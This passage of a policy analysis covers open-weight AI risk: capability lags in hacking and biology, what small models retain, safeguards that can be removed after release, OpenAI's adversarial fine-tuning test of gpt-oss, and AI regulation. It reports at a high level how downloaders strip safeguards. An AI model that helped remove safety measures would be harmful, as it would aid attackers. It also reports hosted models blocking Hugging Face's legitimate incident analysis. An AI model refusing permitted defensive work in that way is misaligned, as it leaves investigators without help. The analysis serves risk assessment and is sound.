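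The evidence on biology is less direct, because nobody can ethically test whether a model helps a novice make a weapon. OpenAI rates a model's biological capability as "High" if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. In July 2025 it began treating ChatGPT Agent as having reached that level, according to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help a moderately resourced state programme develop weapons of mass destruction.

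Failing to rule out a capability is weaker evidence than demonstrating it. An attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill, and AISI's simulated networks have no defenders who respond to intrusions. But the argument only requires that leading models could help, which now seems hard to deny for cyberattacks.

### How far open models trail the leaders

In July 2026 AISI published its first public estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best hosted models in cybersecurity. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested two Chinese open-weight models on 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones for experienced specialists. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as the best hosted models released four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a hosted model released five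 months before it.

The testers also ran the models on a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack requires 32 steps, which they estimate would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months earlier, and then stalled. AISI therefore puts the overall gap at four to seven months, compared with six to ten for most of 2025. It says its setup probably underestimates the open models slightly, because the testers did not tune anything to improve their performance. A full run cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model got less far.

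Other estimates vary with the test. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, gives a gap of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so the longer estimate is probably closer to what a user would notice.

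Some evidence suggests that the gap is growing. Epoch AI earlier estimated it at three months, and *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it has widened slightly since October 2025. The benchmark analysis found that the gap was smallest in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. Hosted models jumped ahead in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will make the same jump. AISI and its American counterpart later tested Kimi K3 together. Aspen Digital reports that the model did better than GLM-5.2 but significantly worse than the newest hosted models.

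All these comparisons count from a model's public release, so they understate how far open models trail the best models companies have built. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, an open model that matches it five months after release is nine months behind. Anthropic at first withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking ability. If companies hold back their most dangerous models for longer, the gap between open and unreleased models will widen even if the gap measured from release stays the same. Nobody outside the companies seems to have measured the gap to unreleased models.

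The gap in ability between open models and the leading model can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. If the length of task that a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months, the leading model handles tasks 1.8 times as long as an open model four months behind, and 2.8 times as long as one seven months behind. When the leading model manages tasks that take an expert ten hours, the open model would manage tasks that take between three and a half and five and a half hours. If progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger difference.

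By contrast, *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes the summer of 2026 as a breakout period, when GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 became able to do much of the programming and agent work that people had paid Anthropic for. The two views are compatible, since open models can become useful for most work while the leading models pull further ahead on the hardest tasks.

An open model becomes dangerous once it can help with a particular attack, even if the best hosted models are far ahead by then. A longer lead delays that moment and gives defenders more time, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* argues. The post estimates that the gap has been about six months for several years. If the hosted models are aligned, meaning that they act as their developers intend, it expects them to use those six months to warn people about dangerous open models and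 help plan a response. Six months is long enough for a software company to fix many flaws, but not for a country to replace its hospitals' old computers.

### What fits on a home computer

None of this concerns small models yet. Kimi K3 needs a server. Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path* points out that it shares the label "open" with many models that run on a laptop. Puri found that the model size needed for a given benchmark score fell about tenfold in a year, which suggests that the gap between laptop models and models like Kimi K3 closes quickly.

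Epoch AI measured this more directly. It took the best open models that run on a single top gaming graphics card, which costs under $2,500, and found that leading models had first reached the same scores 6 to 12 months earlier. These open models have up to about 33 billion parameters, more than a phone can hold. The 6 to 12 month lag already includes the time that open models take to catch up, so adding the two lags together would count that time twice.

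Epoch AI's data end in August 2025, and it does not appear to have updated the estimate, but its general index allows a rough check. In February 2026 Alibaba released Qwen 3.5 Flash, which the index lists as the hosted version of a 35-billion-parameter model. A model of that size fits on a good laptop when compressed to 4 bits per weight. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 144.9, while OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 147.3. The laptop-sized model was therefore at least ten months behind, which is within the earlier range. The score could be off by several points in either direction, and the hosted version may differ from the downloadable one.

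If the lag also holds for biology, models that run on a gaming card would have reached ChatGPT Agent's level between January and July 2026. If it holds for hacking, they would reach Mythos Preview's level between October 2026 and April 2027. These dates are extrapolated from general tests, and there are good reasons to think they are too early.

Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* states that models for personal computers are within reach of billions of people. This overstates access to models that need a graphics card costing over $2,000, since even a basic smartphone costs more than half a month's income in the poorest countries. A determined attacker can afford such a card, however, so the price limits the benefits more than the risks.

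### What small models leave out

A model cannot store more information than its weights can hold. At 4 bits per weight, a four-billion-parameter model takes up two gigabytes and Kimi K3 takes up 1.4 terabytes, 700 times as much. A compressed copy of English Wikipedia alone is roughly 20 gigabytes. A small model must therefore leave out most of what its training text contained, and rare technical details are likely to be among the first things lost.

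Epoch AI's figures show how this can distort a comparison. In August 2025 Tencent's phone-sized Hunyuan-4B scored 61 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, about the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet had ten months earlier. On MMLU-Pro, which covers many more subjects, Hunyuan-4B scored 52, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet had scored 77. The last leading model at Hunyuan-4B's level on that test was Claude 2.1, from November 2023, which puts the small model nearly two years behind.

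Size does not fully explain the result. An eight-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 scored 61 and 74, so twice the parameters and a different teacher nearly closed the gap in MMLU-Pro. Tencent may also have concentrated on science questions in training. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks, so the real lag may be somewhat longer. AISI's results on a simulated network suggest the same for large open models, which fell further behind on a long task than on short ones.

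People often argue that a small model does not need to remember what it can look up. OpenAI's experiments with gpt-oss-120b, its larger open-weight model, support this for biology but not for hacking. When Wallace and colleagues trained the model to do better at biology tests, much of the improvement came from giving it a web browser. In hacking challenges, the browser was nearly useless. The model did not try to browse in 74% of its attempts, and browsing turned up something helpful in only 4%. It failed mostly because it managed its time poorly, used tools clumsily and tended to abandon promising approaches, which are problems that looking things up does not fix.

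Search also cannot supply knowledge that nobody has written down. Part of the biology test used laboratory procedures that experts had carried out themselves and that do not appear online, and the model did worse than the experts on that part. The programmer antirez argues that a model that learned little about a field in its original training cannot make up for that with a few retrieved pages, because it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and calls this "a strong protection". The limit is tighter on small devices because longer texts need more memory.

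That reasoning is plausible, but nobody seems to have tested it by giving models of different sizes the same search tool and comparing them on dangerous tasks. gpt-oss-120b, at about 60 gigabytes, is too large for a gaming graphics card. A search tool also restores some of the control lost with open weights, because websites and search engines can record what a user looks for. Someone who wants to avoid being recorded must work offline and rely on what the model and the laptop already contain.

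### Safeguards after the download

Anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards, and the developer cannot put them back. AISI found that refusals hardly interfered with its tests of the two Chinese models. Researchers have proposed that developers keep a model from learning dangerous capabilities, make its safeguards harder to remove, or build a model too narrow to be useful to an attacker.

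Filtering dangerous material out of the training text has worked best so far. Bengio and colleagues report that it can prevent harmful retraining ten times more effectively than defences added later. The Singapore Consensus describes it as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove after release. Casper and colleagues describe a filter that used less than 1% of the computing power of training, though it also discarded many harmless documents.

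Filtering works best when a developer removes a whole area of science. According to Casper and colleagues, it is much less effective against simple tendencies such as writing toxic text, or when it targets only a niche topic. It may not work at all for hacking, because breaking into a system and defending it require largely the same knowledge. Filtering also doesn't stop a user from pasting in a document that the model wasn't trained on.

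OpenAI removed some hazardous material from the training text of gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted OpenAI model of similar general ability for which the company had not halved the data. This is weak evidence against removing the dangerous material completely, because a model can still learn most of biology from half of the data. Wallace and colleagues suggest that attackers might also gain little by training the model on the missing biology text, but they acknowledge that such training might bring out abilities their own test missed.

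Developers of specialised models would lose the least from a strict filter. An assistant that plans reading lessons in Luganda, for example, does not need to know advanced virology. But most such projects start from a base model by Google, Meta or Alibaba, and only those companies can apply the filter when the base model is trained.

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a finished model hard to change. One version, unlearning, trains the model to lose specific knowledge. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, found that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough retraining will undo any safeguard, and that developers can only hope to make that retraining sufficiently laborious.

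Tamper resistance makes safeguards harder to remove, which deters people who have to do it themselves. But one skilled person can remove them and upload the result for everybody else, and thousands of models with disabled safeguards are already online. Hosting sites can delete such copies, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier for casual users, although motivated ones will find a copy elsewhere. Tamper resistance therefore probably delays the removal of safeguards after a release more than it prevents it.

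Of the three protections, only a narrow design does not depend on the attacker giving up. A program that can only output words from a list will never write anything else. No study seems to have measured this protection, but for a model that small it follows from how the program works. It fails if the narrow task is itself harmful, as with DeepNude, or if the model can output more than its maker intended. Tencent's translator, for example, answered a question about opposites, which suggests that it retains some general ability.

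### What counts as marginal risk

Even a dangerous model does little additional harm if attackers already have something as good. The marginal risk of a release is the difference between two forecasts:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

How much risk a new open model adds depends on what the second forecast includes. If it includes other open models, another of similar quality adds almost nothing. If it includes only hosted models, a new open model may add a good deal even when it is weaker than they are, because nobody can monitor its users. Many child abuse offenders choose open image models, which shows that some criminals value the lack of monitoring. Zhang notes that comparing releases requires a shared baseline, which is often hard to establish.

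Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that the measure can also miss small increases that add up to a large one. Suppose a model needs 60 points on some test to be of real help to an attacker, and the best open model scores 50. Five companies in turn release a model that beats the previous one by two points. Each can truthfully say it added very little, especially as many such tests have a margin of error of several points, but the fifth model scores 60. A developer therefore also has to ask whether its model is dangerous regardless of what others have released.

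Marginal risk can also be negative. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released* argues that open models at the level of capability it discusses reduce the risk of losing control of AI, because they let outside researchers study safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do. antirez fears that restrictions would favour attackers, because volunteers who maintain free software often cannot get into the programmes that give selected organisations access to the best hacking models, while people with bad intentions can train open ones. Zhang is more sceptical, because an attacker needs only one weakness and a defender has to cover them all. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that AI will favour attackers in the short term. Both could be right about different organisations, since access to a tool that finds flaws helps most where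 someone has the time to fix them.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

The most thorough attempt to measure the marginal risk of an open model came before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues acted as the attacker and trained gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it, whereas developers had usually tested how often the finished model refused harmful requests. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) sets out the two questions: whether an attacker could bring the model up to the "High" level in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

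For biology, the team trained the model on specialist questions and on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and taught it to use a web browser. Testing only the released model would have been misleading, because it refused to answer a set of long questions about biological threats and so scored zero. After the hostile training, it scored above OpenAI's estimate for human experts on the same questions. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in procedures, even though the team had trained it for that.

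They compared the result with o3's, which OpenAI had judged to be below "High". The hostile version scored one point higher than o3 on a test of unwritten laboratory knowledge and lower on OpenAI's other three biology tests. On four outside tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek's R1 with a browser by three to five points.

The team trained the model on 264 practice hacking challenges. Its performance on professional-level challenges improved slightly, within the margin of error, and remained behind o3's. Neither model succeeded on any of five simulated networks without hints. The team estimates that an attacker would need 367 tries per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional set. That many tries could be practical for someone privately searching published code for flaws, but not for an intruder who must avoid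 attention.

OpenAI concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field, and that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have added a little new biological capability. They probably overstated the difference between the model and its competitors, because they did not give the competitors the same hostile training.

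METR (2025), an American organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI approve the published text. OpenAI says it adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, and METR judges that OpenAI at least partly addressed each of the six most urgent. METR's remaining complaint is that OpenAI told the reviewers it had set internal thresholds for "High" in advance, but never disclosed them or the reasons behind them. Without this information, outsiders can check the scores but not the conclusion OpenAI drew from them.

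METR also notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider actors with more resources than the imagined attacker. A biology start-up, for example, might retrain the model extensively for legitimate research and publish the result, which others could then adapt further. Open models normally develop through such successive adaptations, so the omission matters more for them than for hosted ones.

Zhang is more alarmed by the same results, stressing that an open model came within about a point of a leading hosted one on unwritten laboratory knowledge, and that the best models were within five points of human experts. Zhang puts gpt-oss slightly behind o3 on this test and Wallace and colleagues put it slightly ahead, but a one-point difference means little. They disagree mainly about which comparison matters, since gpt-oss looked ordinary beside other open models but all of them did uncomfortably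 well compared with human experts.

OpenAI's case for reassurance has weakened. It depended partly on gpt-oss being less capable than o3, but by April 2026 the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index, four points above o3. The index does not measure biology, so this score cannot show that Kimi K2.6 is dangerous, but it does mean that a test from August 2025 provides little evidence about later open models.

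### Four kinds of release

Whether a specialised model is dangerous depends mostly on what capabilities it inherits from its base model and whether adapting or shrinking it adds any. Nobody seems to have run a worst-case test on a word recogniser or an offline translator, so the first two rows below are based on reasoning rather than test results.

| Release | Dangerous ability it inherits | What the language or device work adds |
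|---|---|---|
| Word recogniser | None | None |
| Offline translator | Remnants at most | Access to text in more languages |
| General model adapted to Swahili | Whatever its base has | Fluent Swahili, and perhaps weaker refusals |
| Large general base model | All of it | No ability, but compression puts it on cheaper machines |

A word recogniser of the kind Fendji proposes could only recognise what is on its list. Someone could fill the list with political slogans and use the recogniser to eavesdrop on people, which would be a serious abuse. But even with a longer list or a better microphone, it would not help anyone develop a biological weapon.

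A translation model could turn a dangerous document into Amharic, but the danger would come from the document, which the person would have to find first. Most technical literature is in English or another major language that free tools already translate, so the new model adds something only for a reader of a smaller language who also wants to avoid being monitored. It could also let that person use a capable open model that answers only in English, but the danger would still come from the English model.

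The Swahili model is closer to what critics of open release have in mind. Swahili Gemma 1B has roughly the same capabilities as Google's one-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but with better Swahili. Anyone who reads English could already have downloaded the original, so publishing the adapted version adds almost nothing to the risk of severe harm. If adaptation weakens the model's refusals, that changes little for an attacker who could have removed them from the original. The training text is also unlikely to add much risk, since web pages and school material like those used to train the Chichewa model contain little about pathogens. The main risk the adapted model adds is more convincing fraud in Swahili.

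Adaptation calls for more caution when it involves further training on specialist science or security material, as in METR's start-up example, or distillation from a much stronger model. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba's instruction-following version of Qwen2.5 32B scored 47 on the graduate science questions, while DeepSeek's version of the same model, distilled from R1, scored 62. A team that distils a leading model's reasoning to get better answers in Swahili may also raise the small model's ability in other subjects. The team should therefore test the distilled model instead of relying on tests of the base model.

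The hacking ability of a large general model such as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is already in the weights when the developer publishes them. Teaching the model Hausa would not make it better at hacking. Compressing it would, if anything, make it slightly worse, but compression changes who can run a model and where. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 shrinks Kimi K3 from 5.6 terabytes to 1.4, which still requires a server. The same change shrinks a 35-billion-parameter model from 70 gigabytes to 17.5, so it can run on a laptop that nobody else can inspect instead of in a data centre.

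General models of that size warrant the most attention. In early 2026 they were still slightly below o3 on Epoch AI's index, so they probably also fell short of the "High" level in biology, but developers have had most of a year to improve them since. OpenAI concentrated its worst-case test on gpt-oss-120b rather than the 20-billion-parameter version that fits on a home computer, and no developer seems to have published a comparable test of a newer model in that range. Retraining a 30-billion-parameter model takes much less computing than retraining a leading one, so it would be cheaper both for developers running such a test and for attackers.

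## Laws and controls on release, chips and use

Governments and companies can try to control a model while a developer trains it, when the developer decides whether to publish the weights, when a website distributes them, or when someone uses them. Nearly all of these controls depend on something large or central, such as a data centre, a company that fears fines, or a server that handles every request. Once a small model is on someone's phone, it can run without any of these. But these controls still influence which base models are available, which can affect people who build models for small languages.

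### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold gives a developer extra duties if training a model takes more than a set amount of computation. It is convenient for regulators because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, the program multiplies by every weight once and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more per weight. By this formula, Salamanca and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10²³ operations to train Tiny Aya on six trillion tokens.

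The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 83 times as many as Cohere's model took. Cohere would have had to train a model of the same size on about 500 trillion tokens to reach that threshold.

The table applies the formula to other models. The last two rows are illustrations that assume 30 trillion training tokens. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula includes only the parameters the model uses for each token.

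| Model | Parameters per token | Training tokens | Operations | Share of the EU line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MzansiLM | 125 million | 3.8 billion | 2.9 × 10¹⁸ | Under a millionth |
| Largest SozKZ model | 600 million | 9 billion | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | About 1/300,000 |
| Tiny Aya | 3.35 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²³ | 1.2% |
| Laptop model, mixture of experts | 3 billion | 30 trillion | 5.4 × 10²³ | 5% |
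| Laptop model, ordinary design | 31 billion | 30 trillion | 5.6 × 10²⁴ | 56% |

The EU threshold does not cover language projects, but it probably also misses the general models that fit on a laptop, which are the small models most likely to gain dangerous abilities. A threshold of 5 × 10²³ would cover both laptop models and still exclude Tiny Aya. That would not work for long, because the model size needed for a given benchmark score has been falling. When a model is distilled from a larger one, the formula also omits the computation used to train the larger model.

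Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, describe computation as the common initial measure for deciding which models need more oversight. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, also used this measure. It set its main threshold at 10²⁶ operations and a lower one, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. The lower threshold was sensible because a specialised model can be dangerous at a modest size. Raman and colleagues warn that focusing narrowly on the most advanced capabilities can mean overlooking smaller, specialised tools that may do significant harm.

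A threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models to examine, but a poor way to decide which ones are safe. Limiting the computation people use to run models would work even less well, since Puri's comparison suggests that it would stop ordinary work along with the attacks.

### The AI Act's rules for smaller models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act sets no minimum size for these models, but European Commission guidelines from July 2025 suggest a threshold of 10²³ training operations. MzansiLM and the SozKZ models are far below that threshold, and Tiny Aya is just above it. The guidelines also exclude models that can do only a narrow range of tasks, such as speech transcription, so the African speech recognisers would not count as general-purpose models.

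Under the EU AI Act, the main duties of a provider of an ordinary general-purpose model are to keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training material. The Act waives the documentation and information duties for open-source models, but only if the weights and a description of the design are public and the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model.

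Tiny Aya probably does not qualify for the exemption, because under the guidelines a licence limited to non-commercial use is not open enough. The same restriction stops a Nigerian firm from selling a farming app built on the model. A community licence like the Māori one would presumably fail too, since it restricts who may benefit from the work. The extra paperwork is minor for a company like Cohere but might be harder for a language council with no lawyer.

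The exemption disappears above 10²⁵ operations. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists the added duties as evaluating the model, attacking it to find weaknesses, reporting serious incidents and protecting it against theft. According to the EU's voluntary code of practice, which explains how to comply, developers can hardly monitor an open model after release. Özcan and colleagues note that the code therefore stresses safeguards and documentation before release.

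The Act also covers people who modify someone else's model. As Tse and colleagues summarise the rule, they become providers if they significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model. For Tiny Aya, that is 4 × 10²² operations, so a developer would have to train it on another two trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Microsoft's Chichewa mixture had 433 million tokens, less than a four-thousandth of that. Even a developer who reached the threshold would be responsible only for the modification.

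This helps language projects, but because the rule is based on how much computation a modification takes, it does not stop someone from removing a model's safeguards. Removing them takes very little computation, and the most harmful modifications can take the least.

### Chip controls

Chip controls work because only a few companies make the most advanced AI chips, and training a leading model takes thousands of them. An Nvidia H100 performs perhaps 400 trillion useful operations a second during training. At that speed, Cohere's 256 chips would need about two weeks to train Tiny Aya. Training a model at the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations would take about three years on the same chips, or two weeks on 21,000 chips. A government that can limit the supply of chips can therefore slow the largest projects, but it would hardly affect small ones because they need so few.

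The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies have been able to rent them in data centres abroad, a practice known as remote access. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department released a rule on this practice. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies now need a licence for advanced chips. The Business Times reported, from unnamed sources, that the Chinese AI company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access completely.

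None of these controls apply to phones. Tencent's offline translator runs on an ordinary consumer processor that many people already own. Training a small model is nearly as hard to prevent as running one, since Tukenov needed only eight rented H100s for a few hours.

Chip controls can make Chinese models weaker, but they may also have encouraged the open releases that worry American officials. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, points out that Chinese start-ups have too few chips to serve all their users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets other companies run the models for users.

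Chip controls harm language projects mainly indirectly. Many of these projects build on Alibaba's small Qwen models, and a company short of chips must decide which models to stop training. Small models might be spared because they need the least computing, but a company that gives them away may also see them as the easiest to cut.

### Licences, hosting platforms and monitoring

Licences mostly bind people who would behave well anyway. Tse and colleagues add that limits on use often disappear when someone modifies a model and uploads the new version. An honest developer who downloads that version may break the original terms without knowing they exist.

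Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and the Chinese platform ModelScope have more practical power. They can delete a model, ask users who they are before a download, and scan files for hidden threats. Özcan and colleagues describe a scanner called Guardian, which works with Hugging Face and has helped identify vulnerabilities in thousands of open models. Few language projects have the staff to inspect files themselves, so this kind of scan protects them, and it costs them nothing.

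Tse and colleagues expect identity checks to move to the platforms, since the original developer no longer controls access to the model. A check that takes a researcher at a European university five minutes might take a volunteer group in Malawi weeks if the group is not registered and has no institutional email address. An approved user can also pass the file on by memory card, which is particularly easy with a small model. Strict checks on small models would therefore mostly inconvenience people who follow the rules.

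A provider can monitor use only if requests pass through a server, as they do in a text-message service, even one with a small, open model. An offline app could report on its users, but it would give up the privacy that is one of its main attractions, and anyone who wanted to avoid the reports could run the weights with another program.

### The American dispute of July 2026

In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a very large open model that placed second or third in the world overall in independent rankings. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that a White House official then accused Moonshot of secretly distilling American models on a large scale. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List restricts what companies may export to a listed firm.

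Neither measure could recall weights that people had already downloaded. Sanctions might still affect small projects if they barred American platforms from dealing with a Chinese developer, because most people get its models from those platforms. A rule aimed at a model with 2.8 trillion parameters could then also cut off access to a sanctioned company's four-billion-parameter model.

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and Hugging Face, signed Nvidia's public letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) on 24 July. Google and OpenAI joined over the following weekend. The letter argues that open weights let schools, farms and small firms use a cheap, specialised model for most tasks and pay for a leading one only when they need it. It adds that customers can keep their data and cannot be locked in to one supplier. It concedes that nobody can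 control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But it argues that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure, and that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

The best evidence for the point about defenders comes from Hugging Face, one of the signatories. When OpenAI's test agents broke into its systems that month, Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading hosted models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran the open GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Uren, this allowed it to go through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours rather than the usual days, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. This is only one case, and GLM-5.2 is a server model, but providers that cannot tell investigators from intruders will sometimes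 block legitimate investigations.

Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on 27 July that the company had never called for a ban and that open models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because criminals are seldom legitimate businesses. He asked for tighter chip controls, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He also welcomed proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

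Amodei disagrees most sharply with the letter about who gains from wide access. In biology, an attacker might need only a capable model and materials that are easy to buy, while a country needs years to develop and distribute a vaccine. If that is right, giving both sides the same model helps the attacker. Amodei wants to settle the question by testing instead of assuming the answer, but admits in the post that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

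Later results strengthen the case for tests. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that when Anthropic ran GLM-5.3, an open model from August, on 410 attempts to exploit software flaws, it succeeded 50 times, against 56 for Claude Mythos Preview. The US government's testers put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the leading American models overall. But judging by that one test, anyone with suitable hardware could download a model with most of an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release.

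Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and open models compete with Anthropic's products. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that White House adviser David Sacks was among those who accused Anthropic of using safety to protect its business. These interests justify close scrutiny of the arguments, but they do not show which side is right about biological risks.

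Neither side asked for restrictions on small specialised models. The letter praises them, and Amodei's tests would not cover the weaker ones. Most of the dispute is about models that need a server. Whether the tests would cover the strongest laptop models depends on the threshold for "sufficiently capable", and Amodei's post gives no figure for it.

### A testing framework nobody has seen

The Trump administration has prepared a voluntary framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. Three unnamed people cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) said that it would not apply to any open-weight models. The White House finalised the framework in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found that it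 was still unpublished in mid-October and that there was no clear public account of which models it covers, so the exemption, though credible, is unconfirmed.

Language projects would welcome an exemption for all open models, but it would be hard to justify on safety grounds. Published weights can't be recalled, so testing before release matters more for open models than for hosted ones. The exemption might change little for now. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open models are Chinese, and a voluntary American scheme has little influence over their makers.

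Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues that rules penalising open models would favour closed ones in the US and leave other countries to lead in open ones. In early December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open weights, stressing lower costs across many industries (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

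### China's draft export controls

Beijing may have more influence over the future of open models than Washington does, because it can tell Chinese companies to stop publishing them. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, even barring their public release (CNAS, 2026). Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping called for more openness in AI. Webster is cautious about the speech because Xi also called for "security and controllability", and thinks Beijing has not decided how to balance the two.

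China has good reasons to allow open releases. Webster mentions prestige, business for Chinese cloud companies, and pressure on American competitors' prices. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will change the policy, because the state already watches the networks they would have to use to organise. A serious cyberattack on Chinese interests using an open model seems more likely to change it.

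On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of AI for creating malicious software and restrict exports of AI for finding software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would cover deploying models that contain restricted technology abroad, but not foreign use of a model through a website or app. The controls would not apply to technology that is already public, and open-source exports would get a simpler licence.

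This is almost the reverse of the American order of June 2026, which treated foreigners' access to Anthropic's hosted models as an export. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that such controls can work only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish it. China's draft would apply before publication, so it could be much more effective than trying to restrict copies afterwards.

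CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes the draft as a sign of a possible shift away from China's long support for open models. The draft would at most partly limit language projects' access to these models. Projects can keep using every Qwen model that Alibaba has already published. Future small models would probably pass if their makers could show that the models are poor at hacking. But a general model that writes code can also write some malicious code, and a company unsure what the rules allow may choose to publish nothing. The public consultation ran until 15 November, so the final rules could be narrower.

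### Rules that depend on capability

Several proposals try to avoid a single rule for all open models. Özcan and colleagues suggest tiers in which most models stay fully open. If a model exceeds a safety threshold but has clear scientific value, only verified researchers could apply to download it, much as they do for medical records from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with it in a sandbox, a closed environment that doesn't give them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any tier. Public safety institutes would set the thresholds and test methods, because at present one company can withhold a model as dangerous while another publishes one of similar ability.

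Tse and colleagues, at the Chinese organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.AI, published a more detailed framework in November 2026. It covers only open models near the leading edge and recommends lighter measures for those well below it. A developer first estimates what a well-resourced attacker could get out of the weights after removing the safeguards, as OpenAI did before it released gpt-oss. The result puts the model in one of three zones:

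- Green models get a full open release, with documentation and some follow-up.
- Yellow models get a staged or restricted release.
- Red models stay unpublished until the developer has reduced the risk and tested again.

The framework sets lower danger thresholds for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody can add protection later. It also recommends that developers review the total effect of successive releases.

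Its example of a staged release is Z.AI's own GLM-5.3. Selected security partners tested the model before others got access, and the company published the weights two weeks after launch, which gives most defenders very little time to prepare. Z.AI also helped write the rules and uses its own release as the good example, so its conduct deserves some outside checking.

Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes an exchange with leading American companies, which want a safe harbour from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security and against distillation. To get this legal protection, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent tests. Developers often choose Chinese models because American releases are irregular, so a schedule would let them plan ahead. The proposal would help language projects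 only if the releases included small models with good tokenisers, and companies that did not want the legal protection would not have to publish anything.

| Rule or proposal | Small language model | Strong general laptop model | Open model near the leading edge |
|---|---|---|---|
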